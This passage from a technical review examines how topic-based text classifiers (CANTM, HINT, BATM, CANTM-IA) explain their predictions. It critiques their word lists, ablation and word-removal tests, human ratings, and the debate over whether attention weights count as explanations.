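| Community spread | coronavirus, people, photo, shows | 4 |
| Public authorities | china, india, people | 3 |
| Prominent actors | coronavirus, novel, trump | 3 |
| Conspiracies | chinese, new, virus | 3 |
| Virus origins | novel, outbreak, shows | 3 |
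| Vaccines and treatments | new, novel, vaccine | 3 |
| Virus transmission | claim, spread | 2 |

Only 32 of the 90 places match between the preprint and the journal version, or 35 if "covid" and "covid-19" count as the same word. Many of the shared words would suit any category, and several of the most informative words were dropped. The conspiracy list lost "lab" and "wuhan" and gained "created" and "predicted". The list for virus origins lost "bat" and gained "market" and "indonesia". In the preprint, "cure" was the first word for vaccines and the second for medical advice, but it is on neither list in the journal version.

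Changes like these follow from the derivation, because a class's word frequencies change when its texts do. The retraining texts covered a longer period than the labelled claims. If the researchers used all 7,609 debunks, the texts also came from a wider range of places, because the labelled set was limited to English pages and only 2,880 of the debunks linked to pages in English.

However, the texts may not explain the whole difference. The 2021 lists include "covid-19" and "u.s.", although the rules in the appendix would have removed the number and the punctuation, so the preprocessing seems to have changed too. The classifier behind the 2021 lists may also come from a different training run than the preprint's. To separate these causes, one could freeze one classifier and retrain the decoder several times on the same texts, from different starting values, before switching to new texts.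 If the lists changed a lot on the same texts, even their description of the corpus would be unreliable.

### What the lists are good for

The best defence of the lists is that they accurately, or nearly so, describe what the classifier puts in each class. If "water" ranks high for medical advice, then the claims that CANTM assigns to medical advice often mention water. This helps a fact-checker with thousands of new debunks see what the claims in each category are about.

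The lists also have an advantage over SCHOLAR's covariate weights. CANTM's lists depend on the predicted labels rather than the annotators' labels, so they can reflect the classifier's mistakes. In the confusion matrix published by Song and colleagues, about two-fifths of the claims that CANTM labelled as conspiracies in cross-validation belonged to other categories. Words from such claims count towards the conspiracy list when the decoder is trained on new texts. One could use this by comparing two lists for the labelled claims, one computed from the classifier's predictions on held-out claims and one from the annotators' labels. If "wuhan" were much more frequent in the predicted conspiracies than in the annotated ones, it would be a plausible reason why the classifier confuses conspiracies with virus origins.

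Neither use requires a trained decoder, though. When predictions are confident, the decoder's best result is a table of word counts for each predicted class, which a short program can produce for any classifier. Counting avoids the arbitrary split between R_ct and b and the risk of stopping training too early. It also lets the analyst choose openly between frequencies and ratios, or use the counts to build a naive Bayes surrogate.

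A frequency list misses some words that influence the classifier. An influential word that is fairly rare, like "jab" in the invented example, may not make the top ten. Words that count against a class are even less likely to appear on its list. If the word "minister" stops the classifier from labelling a claim as a conspiracy, few claims in the conspiracy class will contain it. Testing the listed words can identify those that have no effect, but it can't find influential words that are missing from the list.

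Testing a few suspect words by removing them is easy. GATE Cloud allows 1,200 free requests a day, enough to test 600 claims with and without a word such as "trump". Every word could also be tested. CANTM's training took 41 seconds per pass on a single graphics processor, or about 25 claims per second. At that speed, testing all 1,293 labelled claims with each word deleted in turn would take about 20 minutes, given an average of 23 words per claim. This would also measure the influence of "not" and "5G". Averaging the results over the claims in each predicted class would give a list of class words ranked by influence.

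## HINT: topics attached to sentences and labels

CANTM gives every class one list of words, whatever a particular text is about. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) addresses texts that such a list fits badly, like a film review that praises the soundtrack and condemns the acting. Its classifier, HINT (Hierarchical Interpretable Neural Text classifier), attaches a topic and a class label to each sentence and shows how these combine across the document. All documents share the same set of topics, so HINT also yields word lists for the classes, usually several per class. Unlike the SCHOLAR and CANTM researchers, Yan and colleagues tested their explanations by removing words and by asking people to rate the explanations.

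### From sentences to a prediction

HINT cuts a review to at most ten sentences of at most 60 words each. It represents each word by a GloVe vector, a ready-made list of 300 numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The prediction then takes four steps:

1. A recurrent network reads each sentence in both directions and gives every word a vector h and an attention weight α. The weighted sum of these vectors, s, is the sentence's context vector. It carries the evidence about the class, so in a negative review "worst" should get a large weight.
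2. A separate part of the model gives every word a second weight, β, and adds up the GloVe vectors with those weights to get a vector r. An encoder turns r into topic proportions, z = softmax(Wr + b), with 50 topics for reviews and 30 for news. A decoder tries to rebuild r from z.
3. A graph links all the sentences to one another. The model replaces each sentence's context vector with a weighted average over all the sentences, in which those with similar topic proportions count for more.
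4. The model averages the new vectors over the document, and a final softmax layer turns the result into class probabilities.

The training loss is the classification loss plus 0.001 times a topic loss. The topic loss includes a penalty on the inner product of a sentence's context vector and the decoder's output for the same sentence, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Yan and colleagues hoped this penalty would keep label information out of the topics.

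The separation of topic from opinion does not seem to be complete. Two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information, especially when they come from different networks. On the IMDB film reviews, HINT's 20 highest-ranked topic words include "unwatchable" and "flawless", which express opinions.

### How a topic gets its words and its label

SCHOLAR and CANTM take their lists from a decoder, whereas HINT's topic words come from the encoder. If x_w is the GloVe vector of word w and W_k is the column of the encoder matrix W that belongs to topic k, then

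score of word w for topic k = x_w · W_k,

and the ten words with the highest scores make up the topic's list. This works because a sentence's score for a topic, before the softmax, is the sum over its words of β × (x_w · W_k), plus a constant. If "actor" has a score of 3 for an acting topic and a weight of 0.4 in the sentence, it adds 1.2 to the sentence's score for that topic. The listed words are therefore on the path from the text to the topic proportions, and the list ranks them by their effect on the topic rather than by how common they are. For the sports section of the *Guardian*, one of the three test collections, the topic words include "heptathlon", "full-back" and "right-hander", which are distinctive but hardly frequent.

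HINT's word ranking is arbitrary in some of the same ways as CANTM's, unless the encoder and decoder share a single matrix. Adding the same vector to every column W_k changes a sentence's scores for all topics by the same amount, so z stays the same, but the order of the words within each list can change.

Unlike LDA's topics, HINT's also need not consist of words that occur together. On IMDB, their NPMI coherence was −0.068, against −0.032 for LDA and −0.057 for SCHOLAR. A negative value means that the words co-occur less often than expected by chance. HINT did better on the *Guardian* articles, and it scored highest on all three collections on a different measure, which compares the contexts in which words appear. This would make sense if the topics group words with similar GloVe vectors, since "heptathlon" and "full-back" have similar uses but seldom appear in the same article.

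Topics get their class labels through the sentences assigned to them. Yan and colleagues assign each sentence to the topic with the largest share in z, then label the sentence by feeding its context vector into the final classification layer. In a scathing review of an adventure film, two sentences fall under a topic the researchers named "Inconsistent plot", and both are labelled negative. A sentence about a heroine who is shot in the chest and starts limping falls under "Injury" and is labelled neutral. Across the IMDB collection, topics about thrillers and animated films appear as positive, and topics about luxury lifestyles and misogyny as negative.

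The label thus describes the sentences in which a topic occurs. It may give little information about how the topic affects the prediction, because the classifier receives the topics only through the weights in the graph.

### How much the topics can change a prediction

The weight that sentence i gives to sentence j is

e_ij = exp(z_i · z_j) / sum over all sentences m of exp(z_i · z_m).

The formula keeps these weights within a narrow range, which Yan and colleagues do not discuss. The entries of z are proportions that sum to one, so the inner product of two z vectors ranges from 0, when the sentences have no topic in common, to 1, when both are entirely about the same topic. A sentence on the same topic can therefore have at most e¹/e⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one on a completely different topic.

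Suppose that four of a review's ten sentences are entirely about acting and the other six are each about a different topic. If we ignore a step that sets negative numbers to zero, each acting sentence contributes 11.6 per cent of the document vector and each of the others contributes 9.0 per cent. Without topics, each sentence would contribute 10 per cent. The weights would also be equal if all ten sentences were about the same topic or if no two shared a topic.

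The inner product also depends only on whether two sentences share a topic, not on which topic they share. Swapping "acting" and "plot" in every sentence's topic proportions would not change the labels HINT predicts. A topic therefore cannot count for or against a class the way a topic with a coefficient does in supervised LDA.

This makes some of the explanations hard to accept. For example, HINT classified a four-sentence review of a documentary about the Waco siege as positive. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the review's most prominent topic, which is positive, although the topics of the other three sentences are negative. Because the graph weights the sentences so evenly, a more likely reason is that the context vector of the first sentence, which calls the documentary "eye opening", was strongly positive.

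The topics also seem to have a small effect on the labels in the ablation study, in which Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time. Removing the graph lowered accuracy by 0.11 percentage points on IMDB (about 28 of 25,000 film reviews), 0.11 on Yelp and 0.50 on the *Guardian* (about 79 of 15,870 news articles). The Yelp figure is doubtful because HINT's accuracy there is 98.52 per cent in the ablation results but 98.42 in the main results. With the lower figure, the drop would be only 0.01 points.

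Small differences like these may be partly chance. Changing the topics' initial word weights lowered accuracy on IMDB by 0.49 points, more than removing the graph did, even though the topics can hardly affect the prediction except through the graph. The result for the *Guardian* is the best evidence that the graph matters. Its articles are longer, with up to 18 sentences in HINT's version, and removing the graph also halved the explanations' comprehensiveness, from 0.16 to 0.08, though Yan and colleagues computed that measure on only 200 texts. A model trained without a graph can also learn to make up for its absence, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the full model makes little use of the topics.

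### The baselines and their accuracy

Yan and colleagues compared HINT's explanations with those of two other classifiers. The hierarchical attention network (HAN), from 2016, assigns attention weights to the words in each sentence and to the sentences in each document. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) introduced VMASK, a layer that fits into almost any neural classifier just after the word vectors.

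VMASK learns a probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary. During training, it keeps each word vector with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. After training, it multiplies each word vector by its probability. The training objective rewards correct labels and pulls every probability towards one half, so a word's probability should be well above that only if the word helps the classifier. The probabilities give one ranked word list for the whole task, not one for each class.

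VMASK's list acts directly on the input. Chen and Ji found no significant correlation between a word's score and its frequency. On Yelp, "funnest" scored above 0.8, while the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5. When Chen and Ji kept only the two highest-scoring words of each IMDB review, two of their three classifiers gave the same label as for the full review about 80 per cent of the time. VMASK is therefore a hard baseline for other explanations to beat, although it cannot show which class a word favours.

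The three collections used for HINT were IMDB, one- and five-star Yelp reviews of healthcare and related services, and *Guardian* articles from five sections.

| Model (accuracy in 2022, %) | IMDB | Yelp | *Guardian* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHOLAR | 86.10 | 96.87 | 93.97 |
| BERT | 87.59 | 97.52 | 94.28 |
| HAN | 87.92 | 97.70 | 94.34 |
| VMASK with BERT | 88.23 | 98.10 | 94.49 |
| HINT | 89.11 | 98.42 | 95.38 |

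HINT comes first in every column. Yan and colleagues trained HINT and VMASK ten times each and found HINT's lead statistically significant. But the baselines look weak on IMDB. Chen and Ji had reported 91.80 per cent for BERT and 93.04 for BERT with VMASK, both well above HINT, and CANTM had reached 90.00. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap with Chen and Ji to splitting the reviews differently into training and test sets. With 25,000 test reviews, a different random split would normally change accuracy by a few tenths of a point, not by four points. Some of the gap may come from cutting reviews off after ten sentences, if Yan and colleagues also did this for the baselines. The results show that HINT was a competent classifier for its time, but they don't show that its topics give it an advantage over BERT.

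### Removing the topic words

For the word-removal test, Yan and colleagues took the highest-ranked words from each method's list, removed them from the reviews and measured the fall in accuracy. On IMDB they report these results, with some of the removed words:

| Words removed | Fall with VMASK's words, points | Fall with HINT's words, points | Some of VMASK's words | Some of HINT's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
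| 20 | 1.1 | 1.2 | brilliantly, best, tough | unwatchable, dramas, flawless |
| 40 | 2.8 | 3.8 | timeless, lacks, failed | comedies, screenwriter, reporter |
| 60 | 2.3 | 4.6 | recommend, like, poorly | mysteries, funeral, werewolf |

HINT's lists include words such as "screenwriter" and "comedies", which look irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Yet removing them along with the rest of HINT's words hurt the classifier more than removing more opinion words from VMASK's list. Yan and colleagues speculate that people tend to write about certain subjects when they like or dislike a film, so these words carry an implicit opinion. If they are right, HINT's lists show readers something about the classifier that they would not have guessed, as a global explanation should.

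The table supports this only in part. HINT's list also contains plain opinion words, and Yan and colleagues did not remove the subject words separately or report a control with random words of similar frequency. With VMASK's words, the fall was smaller for 60 words than for 40, so a difference of half a point may mean little, unless each row counts only the latest 20 words.

The comparison may also favour HINT for a reason unrelated to its explanations. Each method's words were presumably removed from the reviews that its own classifier then labelled. VMASK's classifier had trained on texts with random words missing, so removing words should affect it less, even if VMASK's list identifies the most influential ones perfectly.

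Even a large fall would not show that the topics caused it. "Screenwriter" is also an input to the recurrent network, so removing the word changes the sentence's context vector as well as its topic proportions. A better test would leave every word in place, swap topic proportions between sentences, and count how many predicted labels change.

Yan and colleagues also correlated the number of words removed with the fall in accuracy, and HINT's lists had the highest correlation on all three collections. A high correlation shows that accuracy falls steadily, but not that it falls far. In the same comparison, they tried removing the words with the largest α, which HINT highlights in a text as relevant to the label, and those with the largest β, which it highlights as relevant to the topic. Each set alone did worse than VMASK's words, so HINT's advantage came from its topic lists.

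The highlighted words did better in combination. Yan and colleagues trained the models on IMDB and tested them on 200 annotated film reviews from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark. They ranked HINT's words by α and β together and removed the top 1 to 50 per cent. HINT had higher comprehensiveness than HAN and VMASK throughout, although its lead shrank as more words were removed. It also had the best sufficiency overall, with HAN close to it when only a few words were kept. This is the strongest evidence that HINT's explanations are more faithful than the baselines', but it concerns words in single reviews, not the topic lists.

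Neither test includes LIME or SHAP, so the tests don't show whether a built-in explanation is better than a post-hoc one. The comparison would have been practical, because Chen and Ji had already applied LIME to BERT with VMASK on IMDB. Deleting the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 12.6 percentage points. In the ablation study, HINT had a comprehensiveness of 0.21 and a sufficiency of 0.11 on IMDB. DeYoung and colleagues reported similar scores for LIME on film reviews, but with a different classifier.

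### Reviews with holes in them

All these removal tests share the weakness that deleting words leaves a text unlike those the classifier learned from. In *Research, Collaboration, Impact! Making text classification more explainable* (2023), Yulan He, one of HINT's three designers, gives the example "This food is delicious". Deleting "delicious" should make the statement neutral, but it leaves the fragment "This food is", and nothing in training determines how a classifier should label that. If the predicted probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, part of the fall may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of the word.

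Yan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kim and colleagues that raises this objection and proposes a remedy. Instead of leaving a gap, one averages the prediction over the words that could fill it:

p(label | text without w) = sum over words v of p(v | rest of the text) × p(label | text with v in place of w).

A language model can supply the first factor. In the restaurant example, the average would include "delicious", "cold", "awful" and so on, each weighted by how likely it is to follow "This food is". Every version is a complete sentence, so a change in the prediction is easier to attribute to the missing word. The method has its own bias, since the most likely replacements in an enthusiastic review will mostly be words of praise, and the average may hide the original word's influence. It also takes a lot of computation when an experimenter removes 60 words at once.

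Yan and colleagues nevertheless used plain removal. The problem was probably mild when they removed 20 or 40 words from the whole vocabulary, because most reviews would lose only a few words. It was much worse at the most extreme setting of the ERASER test, which removes half the words of each review. Comparing two methods on the same classifier would cancel out some of the effect, but HINT, HAN and VMASK are different classifiers and may respond differently to damaged text.

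### What the raters judged

Three people with at least a master's degree in computer science rated the explanations for 100 texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating for | HINT | VMASK | HAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.37 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| Faithfulness | 4.28 | 4.06 | 3.92 |
| Informativeness | 4.11 | 3.93 | 3.79 |

HINT's lead is consistent but small, and agreement among raters was modest (kappa = 0.37). The faithfulness score also does not measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Under the instructions in the preprint by Yan and colleagues, raters checked whether the explanation would lead to the label the model had predicted. They could not observe which words or topics the classifier had used. A program that highlighted positive words whenever the prediction was positive, and negative words otherwise, would get a high score without access to the classifier's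 workings.

HINT also had an advantage because it marks each sentence in red or green according to the label from its own classification layer, so raters could work out the predicted label from the colours alone. For correctness, raters had to guess the label from the explanation, and the instructions called for comparing this guess with the true label. The true and predicted labels are the same whenever the classifier is right, so at an accuracy of about 90 per cent, the ratings for correctness and faithfulness measure nearly the same thing. For informativeness, raters reported whether they could identify the main topic, its polarity and any secondary topic, and only HINT showed topics.

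To make the task easier, Yan and colleagues showed raters only two topics per document and limited each topic's word list to words that occur in the document. Raters therefore never judged HINT's general word lists, which describe a topic across the whole collection, so the ratings are not evidence about those lists either.

A further test compared the models' choices with passages that people had marked in BeerAdvocate reviews as relevant to a beer's look, smell or palate. HINT and HAN each selected one sentence per review. For look, 84.4 per cent of what HINT selected was within the marked passages, against 76.1 per cent for HAN. The figures were 59.4 and 56.0 for smell, and 70.4 and 71.6 for palate. A2R, a system designed to select such passages, scored 84.7 for look, 79.3 for smell and 64.2 for palate.

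VMASK did far worse, with 33.8, 16.0 and 27.0 per cent. Yan and colleagues explain that it can select only separate words, not whole sentences. That would explain why it missed much of each marked passage, but not why so many of the words it selected were outside those passages. In any case, agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, and HINT's score depends on which sentences it chooses, not on the words in its topics.

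### Work since 2022

In 2023 Yulan He described HINT as "explainable by design" and argued that judging words one at a time becomes nearly impossible for long documents. Explanations of long documents do need larger units than words, and a reader can follow three labelled topics more easily than 40 highlighted words. But HINT's design guarantees only that its topics take some part in the prediction, not that they influence it much.

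Yulan He presented HINT alongside two later projects, CUE and GIANT, neither of which repeats or challenges its results. CUE alters a text's internal representation and measures how a classifier's uncertainty changes, in order to identify the words that make the classifier uncertain. GIANT concerns recommender systems. HINT's code is public, so other researchers could test the method by swapping topic proportions between sentences or by comparing its explanations with LIME's on the same trained classifier.

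## BATM and CANTM-IA: two later topic-based classifiers

CANTM's listed words play no part in its predictions, and HINT's topics can only slightly change how much each sentence counts. *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention* (Liu, Greene and Dong, 2022) instead proposed the Bi-level Attention-based Topical Model (BATM), a news classifier that uses topics to select the words that enter the prediction. CANTM-IA, from 2023, keeps CANTM's design but uses BERT's attention weights to decide which words its topics should contain. Both systems therefore rely on attention weights to explain predictions, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can do this.

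### Two layers of attention

BATM represents each word i of an article by a vector eᵢ, usually from GloVe. Its first layer has K attention heads, and each head serves as a topic. Head k gives every word a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one over the article, and averages the word vectors with those weights:

gₖ(i) = vₖ · tanh(Wₖeᵢ + bₖ)

αₖ(i) = exp(gₖ(i)) / sum over words j of exp(gₖ(j))

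hₖ = sum over i of αₖ(i) × eᵢ.

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and vₖ, Wₖ and bₖ are parameters learned in training. If an article had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the words would get 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the topic's weight.

The second layer weights the topics in the same way. It computes a score uₖ = c · tanh(W_H hₖ + b_H) for each topic, and a softmax turns these scores into topic weights βₖ. The document vector is d = Σₖ βₖhₖ, and the class probabilities are softmax(W_C d + b_C).

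With GloVe vectors, a word's score for a topic is the same in every article. To list a topic's words, Liu and colleagues feed the whole vocabulary through the first layer and take the 25 highest-scoring words. This ranks words by attention rather than frequency, and the lists contain rare words such as "serveware" and "obliterans". In the preprint, they instead suggest averaging a word's weight over all articles, which would favour common words if articles without the word count as zero. Both versions of the paper include the same example lists, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

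### From attention to a class

Combining the equations shows how the words reach the prediction. Let a(i) be the word's total weight, the sum over topics of βₖ × αₖ(i), and let r_c be the row of W_C for class c. Then

score of class c = sum over i of a(i) × (r_c · eᵢ) + a constant.

If "senate" has a total weight of 0.1, and its vector gives 4 for politics and 1 for sport, it adds 0.4 to the politics score and 0.1 to the sport score. The words are thus used to compute the prediction, and with GloVe vectors their contributions add up exactly to each class score.

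A topic's word list gives only part of this account because it omits the factor r_c · eᵢ, which determines the class a word favours. Liu and colleagues do not link their topics to classes. They could have made a word list for each class by ranking the vocabulary by r_c · e minus its average over all classes.

High attention also doesn't guarantee influence. Take a BATM with a single topic, and let S be an article's class score without the constant. Deleting a word with attention α and class score s = r_c · e lowers S by

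α × (s − S) / (1 − α).

If s equals S, deleting the word changes nothing, even if it had half the attention. This can easily happen in an article about hockey, where almost every noun points to sport.

### Accuracy and coherence

Liu and colleagues tested BATM on two collections. MIND-15 has about 128,000 articles from Microsoft's news site, in 15 categories and averaging 520 words. News-26 has about 201,000 headlines with short descriptions from HuffPost, in 26 categories and averaging 30 words. They used 180 topics for MIND-15 and 30 for News-26. One version of BATM takes its word vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, instead of GloVe.

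| Model (accuracy in 2022, %) | MIND-15 | News-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastformer with GloVe | 79.97 | 69.33 |
| BATM with GloVe | 79.75 | 69.72 |
| BERT | 82.12 | 75.01 |
| Longformer | 82.71 | 74.87 |
| BATM with DistilBERT | 82.82 | 75.74 |

Fastformer and Longformer are attention-based networks designed for long texts. BATM with DistilBERT was the most accurate model on both collections, though its lead over Longformer on MIND-15 is smaller than the variation between training runs. However, Liu and colleagues say that its topics are much less meaningful than those of the GloVe version, because each DistilBERT vector also carries information from the surrounding words. The GloVe version was less accurate than BERT by 2.4 points on MIND-15 and 5.3 on News-26.

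With GloVe, average topic coherence, measured by C_v, was 0.58 on MIND-15 and 0.56 on News-26. One clear topic, which includes "voter", "impeachment" and "electorate", scored 0.76. But Liu and colleagues could not name four of the 16 topics they print, including one that scored 0.61. Another of the four scored only 0.30 but has a recognisable theme, because it consists mostly of American place names, beginning "bellefonte, balcones, ellijay, intracoastal, titusville".

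*Topic-Centric Explanations for News Recommendation* (Liu, Greene and colleagues, 2023) compares BATM's topics with LDA's. LDA's were clearly more coherent by NPMI, while the two were similar on a measure that compares word vectors. The paper also shows how BATM's topics would serve as explanations. For each article, the system highlights the highest-scoring words from the three topics with the most weight. One topic was active in nearly every article. It highlighted "interview", "family" and "life" in a story about the British royal family, and "lending" and "federal" in one about interest rates. This is partly because the softmax makes every topic distribute its full weight over the words of an article, even if none of the topic's top 25 words occurs there. A topic's general word list may therefore be a poor guide to which words the topic selects in a given text.

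### The entropy penalty

Liu and colleagues wanted each topic to concentrate on a few words, so they tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × average over topics of entropy(αₖ),

where entropy(αₖ) = −sum over i of αₖ(i) × log αₖ(i). Entropy is zero if a topic puts all its weight on one word, and log n if it spreads the weight evenly over n words. An entropy of 3.17 is therefore equivalent to an even spread over about 24 words.

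| λ | Accuracy, MIND-15 (%) | Equivalent number of words per topic | Accuracy, News-26 (%) | Equivalent number of words per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.50 | 23.8 | 70.03 | 8.8 |
| 0.0001 | 79.03 | 9.5 | 69.39 | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 72.86 | 1.0 | 58.16 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 65.66 | 1.0 | 49.36 | 1.0 |

A mild penalty lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on MIND-15 and by less than a point on News-26. A stronger one reduced each topic to a single word per article and lowered accuracy greatly. Liu and colleagues report coherence only without the penalty, so there is no evidence that the penalty made the topics easier to understand.

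It may not make them more faithful either. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) forced the attention of several text classifiers onto fewer words. This did not make the predictions depend on fewer input words, and on film reviews the attention weights agreed less with other measures of word importance. Their classifiers mixed information between words before applying attention, so the result applies more directly to BATM with DistilBERT than with GloVe.

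Researchers have since made attention sparser in large language models with much less damage to performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies the penalty to a trained model while holding its prediction error to a set limit. Performance then stays close to the original, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the 2025 paper warns against treating the resulting sparse circuits as complete explanations.

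### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. They mostly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts, and even randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little.

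They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges cover the two classes in each task:

| Task | Agreement with a recurrent encoder | Agreement with an averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
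| News, world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, as BATM does with GloVe. Its attention agreed better with the gradients partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed them, so a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But attention also agreed much better with the effect of deleting single words, by about 0.375 on average.

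Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted label changed. In networks with attention over sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of texts kept their label both when the sentence with the most attention was removed and when a random one was. They then ranked items by measures such as attention and gradients, and removed them from the top until the label changed. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and ranking by the product of the two often worked best. That fits the equations for BATM, in which a word's influence depends on both its attention and its class score.

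Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, cut off from the network that normally computes them. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first. To make a fairer comparison, they trained whole networks to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

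Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore held some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and they cautioned against treating attention as the only faithful account of a prediction.

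### What this means for BATM

Liu and colleagues cite this dispute but do not try to settle it. They believe that attention can give a plausible explanation if applied correctly to a suitable task. The GloVe version of BATM has an advantage over most of the models in the dispute, because each vector represents one word and attention to it cannot actually be attention to neighbouring words. The DistilBERT version does not have this advantage.

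It is less clear that BATM needs its attention weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced attention with equal weights on two topic-classification tasks, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroups. They excluded both tasks from their later experiments because attention cannot explain much about a classifier that does not need it. BATM also classifies news by subject, but Liu and colleagues report no version with equal weights. Equal weights would make its document vector a plain average of the word vectors. If that version gave similar accuracy, the topics would explain little.

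The division into topics is even less certain than the total weight of each word. If two equally weighted topics split their attention weights between "vote" and "court" as 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, each word gets half of the total. Two topics that each split them evenly would give the same document vector, and so the same prediction. The prediction alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one division over the other, though Wiegreffe and Pinter could fairly reply that BATM computed only one of them.

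Liu and colleagues did not remove words from articles or alter the attention weights to test their explanations. In 2023 they planned a user study.

### CANTM-IA

Liang and colleagues built CANTM-IA to classify reports of armed conflict and unrest, because governments and aid organisations need to respond to such events quickly. They did not think topics alone were enough for a task where mistakes can be serious. CANTM lacked an analysis showing that its classifications were reliable, and its topics contained too many neutral words.

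CANTM-IA therefore adds scores for the importance of each word. BERT places a special token at the start of every text, and its final vector represents the whole text. CANTM-IA averages the attention from this token to each piece of a word in BERT's last layer into a saliency score. The words with the highest scores, either the top 10 or the top 50 per cent, form the rationale, which the system presents as the reason for the label. The decoders then learn to reconstruct the saliency scores of the rationale instead of the word counts of the full text.

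Liang and colleagues also simplified CANTM's second autoencoder. CANTM gives the predicted class probabilities to both the encoder and the decoder, while CANTM-IA gives them only to the encoder. The decoder's input seemed redundant because the latent values it receives already contain information about the class.

The data were 472,681 reports in six categories from ACLED, a project that records conflict events around the world. Liang and colleagues added 50,000 ordinary news texts as a seventh class and tested the models on 104,539 texts.

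| Model (2023) | Accuracy, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.38 | 97.49 |
| CANTM | 97.51 | 97.60 |
| CANTM, then one pass of CANTM-IA training | 97.66 | 97.75 |
| CANTM-IA, top 10% of words | 97.74 | 97.87 |
| CANTM-IA, top 50% of words | 97.80 | 97.91 |

The best version classified about 300 more texts correctly than CANTM and 440 more than BERT. The differences are small partly because ACLED's reports are so uniform that even BERT made few mistakes. Liang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs. They also changed the reconstruction target and the decoder's input together, so we cannot tell which change helped.

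The class word lists changed more than the accuracy did:

| Category | CANTM | CANTM-IA, top 50% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | report, protest, people, city, government, members, held, workers, gathered, protested | protest, protested, demonstrated, held, protesters, gathered, staged, demonstration, workers, demanding |
| Battles | forces, military, fatalities, killed, positions, clashed, militants, taliban, coded, azerbaijan | clashed, killed, clashes, fire, attacked, clash, fired, attack, small, militants |

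The new lists are more plausible. If training otherwise works as in CANTM, they should also rank words differently, because a word's probability for a class would approach its share of the total saliency in the texts predicted as that class, rather than its share of the words. For example, if "report" has a saliency of 0.01 in each of 80 texts and "clashed" has a saliency of 0.05 in each of 40, "clashed" would now rank higher, with a total of 2.0 against 0.8.

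This brings the lists closer to the classifier only to the extent that attention measures influence. BERT's last layer applies attention to vectors that 11 earlier layers have mixed, so the 2019 objections apply much more strongly to CANTM-IA than to BATM. As in CANTM, the decoders are not used to compute the prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that the rationales explain both the topics and the labels, because they guide the topics, which the classifier then uses. But the classifier uses only the latent values, not the topics' words.

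Liang and colleagues do not test the rationales or the word lists by changing the texts. They compare rationales on a single report, which begins "Property destruction:" and describes soldiers destroying a statue and a church. They approve of CANTM-IA's rationale because it focuses on words such as "soldiers", "destroyed" and "church". But the opening phrase may be enough to determine the label, since "property" and "destruction" are the first two words on CANTM's list for the category "strategic developments". Deleting first the phrase and then the words they single out would show which of them the prediction depends on.

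## Post-hoc explanations compared on movie reviews

A post-hoc method changes the words of a text, runs the trained classifier on each altered copy, and uses the results to infer which words matter. It doesn't need a topic model, and it usually doesn't need access to the classifier's weights. These scores measure a word's influence on the classifier, at least on the altered texts, whereas CANTM's weights only reflect word counts. But most post-hoc methods explain one text at a time. Making a word list for a class requires combining scores from many texts, and how they are combined can make the list depend on word frequency again.

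### Scoring the words of one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain one review, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's probability f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a linear model g, with one weight per word, by minimising

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy departs from the original, so copies that keep most of the words count more. The user limits the number of words, often to ten, and the weights of those words are the scores. A negative score means the word counts against the class.

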